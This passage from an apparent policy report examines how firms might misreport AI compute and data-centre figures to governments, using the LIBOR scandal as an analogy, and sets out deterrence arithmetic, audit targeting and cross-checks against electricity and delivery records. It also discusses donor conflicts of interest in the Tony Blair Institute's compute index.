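Non-response is harder to interpret. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* quotes an Irish government department as saying that no EU member state could supply full information for the first report on data centres. Much of the gap had innocent causes. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, explained that operators needed identification numbers from national authorities before they could file, and that many authorities had no process for issuing them. Only Germany and the Netherlands, which had their own laws, were enforcing deadlines. Yet the Dutch response rate was lower than the French, so enforcement explains only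 part of the difference between countries.

A company with something to hide can go unnoticed among companies that are late by mistake. If three small operators miss the deadline through confusion and two large AI companies miss it on purpose, the records don't show which absences were deliberate, even though the two AI companies may hold most of the country's capacity.

The reported figures can also be wrong. Some European operators reported more energy use for their computing equipment than for the whole site, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. That is impossible, because the site's total includes the equipment. These entries look like mistakes, and nobody has shown that an operator falsified its figures.

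A self-interested firm may not need to falsify anything, because the rules give it some choice in what it reports. EU operators, for example, can sometimes report a building's maximum power instead of the power of its machines. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the rating rules would also let operators of unopened data centres obtain a label based on the performance they expect after two years of operation. An optimistic forecast would appear on a public label before anyone could test it.

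### The LIBOR case

In a documented case from banking, firms misreported a figure in which they had a stake. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, a panel of banks stated the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The official rate was the average of their answers after the highest and lowest quarters were removed. Companies used it to set payments on loans and on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another price or rate.

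Traders at several banks held derivatives linked to LIBOR and asked colleagues to submit rates that suited their positions. During the financial crisis, some managers also wanted low submissions, because a high rate suggested that other lenders did not trust their bank. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million, and other banks later paid larger sums.

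Dropping the highest and lowest submissions did not prevent manipulation. Suppose eight banks submit rates of 2.96, 2.98, 3.00, 3.01, 3.03, 3.04, 3.06 and 3.08%. Without the two highest and two lowest, the average is 3.02%. If the bank at 3.04% submits 2.90% instead, its rate is dropped, but 2.98% moves into the middle four and the average falls to 3.005%. On $10 billion of contracts, that change is worth $375,000 over three months.

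A national compute total is easier to distort in one respect, because it adds up every reported figure, including the extremes. If one firm owns half of a country's capacity and overstates its own capacity by 20%, the reported total rises by 10%.

The comparison with LIBOR fails in other ways. LIBOR submissions were often opinions about loans that had not taken place, so there was no transaction to check them against. Reports of compute can be checked because accelerators are physical objects that need electricity and cooling, and their owners have invoices for them. LIBOR also set payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, so a tiny change could bring an immediate profit. No comparable contracts depend on a country's FLOP/s. A firm that misreports its compute usually gains only if a government then makes a favourable decision, which is slower and less certain. The LIBOR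 case shows what firms may do when incentives are strong and checks are weak, but not how common misreporting of compute is.

Each bank's LIBOR submission was published the same day, which gave a bank in trouble a reason to understate its borrowing costs. In 2012, a review for the British government recommended delaying publication by three months and having banks support their submissions with transaction records. An office that counts accelerators could similarly require purchase records and delay the release of any individual companies' figures.

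### When misreporting pays

A simple test compares a firm's gain from misreporting with the penalty it can expect. Suppose that the firm keeps the gain, G, even when the authorities catch it. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, misreporting pays on average when

G > p × F

If a firm would gain 10 million from misreporting and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 50 million to deter it, because at 50 million the expected penalty equals the gain. If a firm that is caught must also give back the gain, misreporting is profitable on average when (1 − p) × G > p × F, where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain and F is the penalty. The necessary penalty then falls to just above 40 million.

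| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the firm keeps a gain of 10 million | Penalty needed if it must repay the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 200 million | Above 190 million |
| 20% | Above 50 million | Above 40 million |
| 50% | Above 20 million | Above 10 million |
| 80% | Above 12.5 million | Above 2.5 million |

The table supports improving detection rather than raising fines. A court may hesitate to fine a company 200 million over a statistical return but could plausibly impose a fine of 12.5 million.

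The model uses one fixed chance of detection, although large lies are easier to catch than small ones. A firm that claims twice its real number of chips will probably fail a comparison with its electricity bill, while a firm that adds 5% will be within the margin of error of almost any check. Detection also becomes more likely as a firm repeats the lie. If it files a false return every year and each has an independent 20% chance of discovery, the authorities have a 67% chance of finding at least one within five years. The model also leaves out damage to the firm's reputation, the personal liability of managers, and employees who would refuse to sign a false return.

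The failure to allow for honest mistakes is a more serious omission. In the EU's first reporting round, nearly a quarter of the data centres failed a plausibility check. A fine of 50 million for every wrong entry would mostly have punished firms that were confused about units. It makes more sense to reserve heavy penalties for deliberate falsehoods and for firms that ignore a request to correct an error.

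The penalty for filing nothing also has to be high enough to outweigh the gain from hiding capacity. If the penalty is 60 million for a false return but only 100,000 for a missing one, a firm that gains 10 million from hiding its capacity will not file.

### An index and its funders

Governments also use figures they did not collect. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) compared 55 countries on 25 indicators, using data from the market research firm Omdia. The institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* added 12 countries, dropped seven indicators and introduced four new ones.

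The index measures the whole compute ecosystem, including skills and energy, so a country can improve its position without adding chips. Israel rose from 35th to 16th for training programmes in the 2024 edition after gaining three Microsoft partners, two Hewlett Packard Enterprise partners and one Linux Foundation partner. A country needs skills to use its machines, but this indicator lets vendors raise a country's standing by expanding their own training networks.

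The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) has a large donor with an interest in the subject. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) found that Larry Ellison, the founder of the cloud and software company Oracle, gave TBI $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. TBI's turnover was about $121 million in 2022 and $145.3 million in 2023, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024). Ellison's $130 million is less than half of the turnover for those two years alone, so it was less than half of TBI's income from 2021 to 2023.

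The web versions of both indices name their steering committee members and the members' employers. In 2024, eight of the 12 members came from technology companies, an investment firm or the trade association techUK, and the companies included Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither web version names TBI's donors, so readers who see an Oracle employee on the committee cannot tell that Oracle's founder was financing the institute.

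In an earlier annual statement, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) disclosed a "long-standing partnership" with the Larry Ellison Foundation and joint work with Oracle on health systems. But the summary of its 2024 accounts, in *Financial Statements and Reports* (2025), refers only to a "diversified funding model" and names no donors. Lighthouse Reports had to combine TBI's accounts with American non-profit filings to find the full amount. According to Agência Pública, TBI's chief policy strategist has said that there was "no conflict of interest" and that donations are ringfenced.

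There is no evidence that Ellison or Oracle changed a number in the index. Lighthouse Reports interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously, and their accusations concern TBI's advice to governments. The 2023 edition of the index advises countries to build strong relationships with large technology companies, which would suit Oracle, but it also proposes public computing infrastructure and a global register of leading-edge chips, which some of those companies might not welcome.

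Readers can check some of the figures with simple arithmetic. The 2024 edition reports that Microsoft spent $10 billion on 462,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips, or about $21,600 each, which is low but plausible for a bulk buyer. The same edition mentions a planned data centre in Tokyo of "3.63-million MW", over 600 times the new capacity it gives for the whole United States over three years. If the unit should be megawatt-hours a year, the average is 414 MW, which is believable for a large campus. This mistake has no obvious connection to anyone's interests, and declaring every donor would not have prevented it.

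A better disclosure would state on the index's page who paid for the study, which donors have a stake in its conclusions, and who chose the indicators. This disclosure would matter most when TBI uses such figures to argue for spending. In July 2025 TBI put Britain's share of global computing power at 3% and called for a rapid expansion of infrastructure, according to UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025).

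### Declarations, chairs and statistical offices

A declaration of interests helps readers decide how far to trust a document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that policymakers might have read one prominent policy paper very differently if its authors' conflicts of interest had been clear. Even in academic work, the rules on disclosing industry funding in technology studies are lenient, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Every expert group should require a declaration because it takes almost no effort, but it does not show whether a figure is wrong or by how much.

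Appointing a chair from the public sector is most useful early on, when a group is choosing its definitions. It does not eliminate conflicts of interest, because public officials and academics have interests too. For example, the director of a public supercomputing centre may believe that the country needs a larger supercomputer, and would also benefit from one.

An independent statistical office can keep measuring compute separate from promoting the industry, but its staff still need technical help. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because the private sector pays more. Secondments from companies can build expertise, but also raise worries that officials will favour a past or future employer. Advisory councils bring together different views, but their advice depends on who sits on them.

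An office can also get advice through public consultation. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little evidence that public comments alone let industry control the information regulators receive.

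That finding is reassuring about open consultation, but the study counted citations and did not measure influence. A company can change a rule by suggesting a sentence that cites nothing, as the history of the EU secrecy clause suggests. An office can reduce this risk by writing the first draft of its definitions itself, publishing all the comments, and explaining each change it makes in response.

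### Audits

The EU's draft rules rely mainly on automatic checks and reviews by member states, and list audits only as a possible later addition. Automatic checks are good at catching accidental errors, such as a return that shows computing equipment using more energy than the whole building, but they are poor at catching figures that an operator has falsified consistently. If an operator inflates its power, energy and water figures by 30% each, the ratios between them stay the same and the return passes.

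An auditor can compare the return with purchase invoices, equipment lists and electricity meters, then visit the site and count machines. This takes time, so the choice of sites matters. Suppose a country has 1,000 reporting data centres and the 50 largest hold 70% of the capacity. If the office audits 100 sites a year at random, each false return has a 10% chance of inspection, and the audits cover about 10% of capacity. If it audits the 50 largest and 50 of the rest at random, the audits cover nearly 72% of capacity, and each smaller site still has about a 5% chance of inspection.

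Targeting the largest sites also makes penalties more realistic, because smaller fines can deter firms when detection is more likely. If a firm stands to gain 10 million, the fine must exceed 100 million when the chance of detection is 10%, but need only be slightly above 10 million when detection is almost certain.

### Comparing a return with outside records

An office can decide where to send its auditors by comparing each return with records that the operator does not control. For example, an operator seeking a subsidy might report 30,000 H100-class chips at one site. At 1.4 kW per chip, the chips would need 42 MW of IT power. With a 14% overhead for cooling and power conversion, the building would need about 48 MW.

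| Source | What it records | Chips implied |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own return | 30,000 |
| Electricity company | A peak of 30 MW for the whole building | At most about 18,800 |
| Satellite analysts | Cooling for 28 MW of IT power, accurate to within a factor of 1.4 | 14,300 to 28,000 |
| Server makers | Deliveries of 20,000 accelerators to the site | 20,000, if none moved in or out |

All three outside sources imply fewer than 30,000 chips. The electricity and satellite estimates both assume 1.4 kW per chip, so they are not fully independent. At 1 kW per chip, the electricity record would imply about 26,300 chips, still below the operator's figure.

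The office should not conclude from this that the operator lied. Some chips may still be in boxes, or may have come from another of the company's data centres. The operator may also have counted an order that has not yet arrived. The office should ask for an explanation and then inspect the site. If the auditors find 20,000 chips, the number in the return was 50% too high.

Electricity records make it easier to catch firms that exaggerate their capacity than firms that hide it. If an operator with 20,000 accelerators reported only 10,000 to avoid regulation, its electricity use would not contradict the report, because ordinary servers could be using the rest of the power. Delivery records would be more useful, since the operator would have to explain what had happened to the other 10,000.

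### What excluding firms would cost

The main objection to excluding companies from the measurement to avoid conflicts of interest is that the figures would become much less accurate. Epoch AI's outside estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, for example, was about 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed. Even if Amazon had overstated its count by 20%, its figure would be far closer to the truth than the outside estimate was. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of the industry.

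This objection is strong for records that only the firm has, such as chip counts and workloads, but weaker for decisions about what to count. A committee needs engineers to explain why 8-bit and 16-bit ratings differ, or whether a colocation operator can answer a particular question, but it can decide without their votes whether a foreign-owned data centre counts as national capacity.
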